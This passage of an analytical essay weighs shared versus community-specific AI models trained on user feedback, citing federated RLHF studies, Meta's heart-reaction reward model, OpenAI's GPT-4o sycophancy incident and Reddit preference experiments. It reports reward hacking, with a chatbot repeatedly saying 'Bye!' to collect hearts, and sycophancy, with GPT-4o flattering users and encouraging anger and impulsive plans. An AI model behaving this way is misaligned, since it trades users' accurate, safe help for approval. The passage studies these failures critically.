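A well-calibrated set could also include a reward model that most people would find abhorrent. The researchers prove a limit on the total weight of such outliers, but it is loose. If even the best single reward model disagrees with a quarter of people's choices, the theorem doesn't guarantee that outliers make up less than a third of the set.

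### Community versions of a shared model

Reward ensembles treat annotators as anonymous. Another approach starts with existing communities and lets each shape its own model. Federated learning helps when their data is private. In its basic form, a central server sends each participant a copy of the model. Each participant trains the copy briefly on their own data and sends back only the changes to its parameters. The server averages the changes, updates the model and repeats the process.

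The same process could teach a model social norms. Under one proposal, users' feedback would continually make small changes to some of the model's parameters. Each community's feedback would shape its own version of the model, while feedback from everyone would keep all the versions within limits. A religious community's chatbot might recommend the community's dietary rules while noting that most people don't follow them. Since nearly everyone condemns terrorism, no version could easily endorse it. The proposal is only a sketch, and it leaves open how strong the general feedback should be to limit the versions without making them all the same.

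The obvious danger is that training would favour popular answers over true ones. Feedback doesn't show whether a user thought an answer was false, offensive or just unwelcome. If most users dislike hearing that a basic income did not reduce employment in some town, their reactions will train the model to stop saying so. The model would also serve people with unusual values less well. Someone who has concluded that eating meat is wrong, when 90 per cent of people think it is fine, should be able to explore what follows without having to defend the premise every time.

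One remedy is to reward the model for how it handles disagreement rather than for which side it takes. Feedback would penalise it only for presenting a contested claim as settled or ignoring a serious opposing view. With the person who rejects meat, the model could reason from her premise and only mention that the premise is unusual when a controversial conclusion depends on it.

This remedy works better for values than for facts. Someone still has to decide which claims are contested. If the developer counts objections, a determined group could make a well-established fact look doubtful, while a mistake that everybody shares would carry no warning. To avoid both problems, the developer would need evidence from outside the feedback, such as the town's payroll records.

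Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested a simpler federated system in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. A central model answers survey questions, and each country scores the answers using a small model that predicts its own people's preferences. Only the scores go back to the server, which combines them to train the central model. They point out that the rule for combining scores determines whose preferences count. Averaging can leave some groups badly served, while using only the lowest score helps the worst-off group at the others' expense.

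The same researchers' later method, in Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, gives each group a weight proportional to

e^((1 − h)/0.1),

where h is a running average of the group's past scores. If one group has averaged 0.8 and another 0.7, they get weights of 27 and 73 per cent. This raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging, and in most tests it cost less overall than using the lowest score. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the scores came from predicted survey answers instead of live reactions. All the groups also ended up sharing one model, so the experiments tell us little about community versions.

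### What reactions teach a model

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a message, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then used it, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and compared the versions in live use:

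| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 per cent increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model's tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also said goodbye more often, because people tend to add a heart at the end of a conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said "Bye!" repeatedly to users who had not finished. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward without doing what its designers wanted.

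Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. A community that trained its chatbot this way would risk unintentionally weakening the chatbot's accuracy and safety limits.

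OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not establish how much the clicks contributed on their own. Users in a small trial had liked the new model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

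In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised more personalisation. That would help users who dislike flattery, but personalisation can also cause flattery. OpenAI found that the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases.

Supporters and opponents of a basic income may both click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. A single model trained on both groups' clicks can win approval from everyone by agreeing with whoever is asking. Separate versions for each community wouldn't remove this incentive, and could make agreement even easier because each version would need approval from only one side.

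### Do local norms need local models?

Reactions may still contain useful information about what a particular community values. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models could recognise it, using 75,000 comments from 15 forums on Reddit. Half the comments had scores in the top 5 per cent for their forum, and half came from the bottom 70 per cent. The researchers measured how often a model would rank a random popular comment above a random less popular one, so guessing scores 0.5:

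| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the forum's description and the comment being answered | 0.62 |
| Small language models trained on the forums' comments, with the same context | 0.70–0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a text classifier, trained on all 15 forums together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each forum (average) | 0.74 |

With simple prompts, general-purpose models missed more than 80 per cent of the popular comments. GPT-4o tended to favour comments that showed effort and mark down swearing, short jokes and references that only regulars would understand. In expert forums, it overvalued comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Choosing the least toxic comments did slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that a general idea of good behaviour is a poor guide to what a particular community values.

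Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising local preferences takes training on the community's own data. Their results support training on Reddit votes more clearly than training a separate model for each forum. Training a separate ModernBERT for each forum raised the score by only 0.01, much less than the typical variation between forums, although a simpler classifier gained 0.04. The comparison with GPT-4o is also imperfect because GPT-4o answered only yes or no, which tends to lower its score. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and the researchers did not test the latest models. A comment's votes also depend on when it appeared and how many people saw it, not only on what the community values.

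### What to share and what to separate

The case for a shared model is strongest on facts. Whether employment fell in a town doesn't depend on who is asking. If each community's reactions shaped what its chatbot presented as fact, supporters and opponents of a basic income might get different employment figures and never find out. Safety limits also lose their purpose if any community can vote to remove them.

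Separate models also cost more. Meta used 256 high-end chips for one to two days for each round of training on hearts. Small add-ons to a shared model, which Goyal and colleagues favour, are much cheaper. But a company with hundreds of community versions would have to test each one for faults such as the flattery that OpenAI's checks missed in one model. Each version would also draw on less data. Splitting a random sample of 1,000 people into 20 communities of 50 raises the margin of error from about three percentage points for the whole sample to about 14 for each community.

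However, when people want different things, a single model that gives everyone the same kind of answer will disappoint some of them. If 55 per cent of users want recommendations and 45 per cent want neutrality, two versions can satisfy both groups. Competition between companies may not provide this variety. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites research in which models from different providers showed similar political bias.

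Taken to its limit, this argument leads to a model for every user. Few people give enough feedback to train one, so developers can instead describe each user as a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate that mixture from a handful of the user's choices. Halpern and colleagues warn in their social-choice survey that such personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. The pairwise calibration researchers prefer a small set of reward models partly for this reason. The size of the risk is uncertain, because neither Meta nor OpenAI reported whether users' opinions had narrowed.

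Community versions could also create echo chambers, and they could hide disagreement within a community just as averaging a country's views hides disagreement within the country. A chatbot trained on a religious community's feedback would learn the majority's view of the rules. A member with doubts might then hear that view even in private, from a chatbot that seemed to be answering them personally.

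The boundaries between communities also matter, because if every community had an equal say in the general feedback, one could double its influence by splitting in two. Paraphrases can similarly change which answer wins under the Borda rule.

A developer can avoid some of these problems by using the same evidence and safety limits in every version while letting tone and customs vary. On contested values, the chatbot could set out the main views by default and argue for one of them on request. Everyone who asked about a basic income would see the same employment figures, and a user could also ask for the argument based on low taxes, which would be clearly labelled as such. This user would know that they had chosen a view and could choose another, unlike someone whose chatbot had silently adapted to their reactions. This default isn't neutral, though, because a community that considers a moral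 question settled may object to seeing it presented as open.
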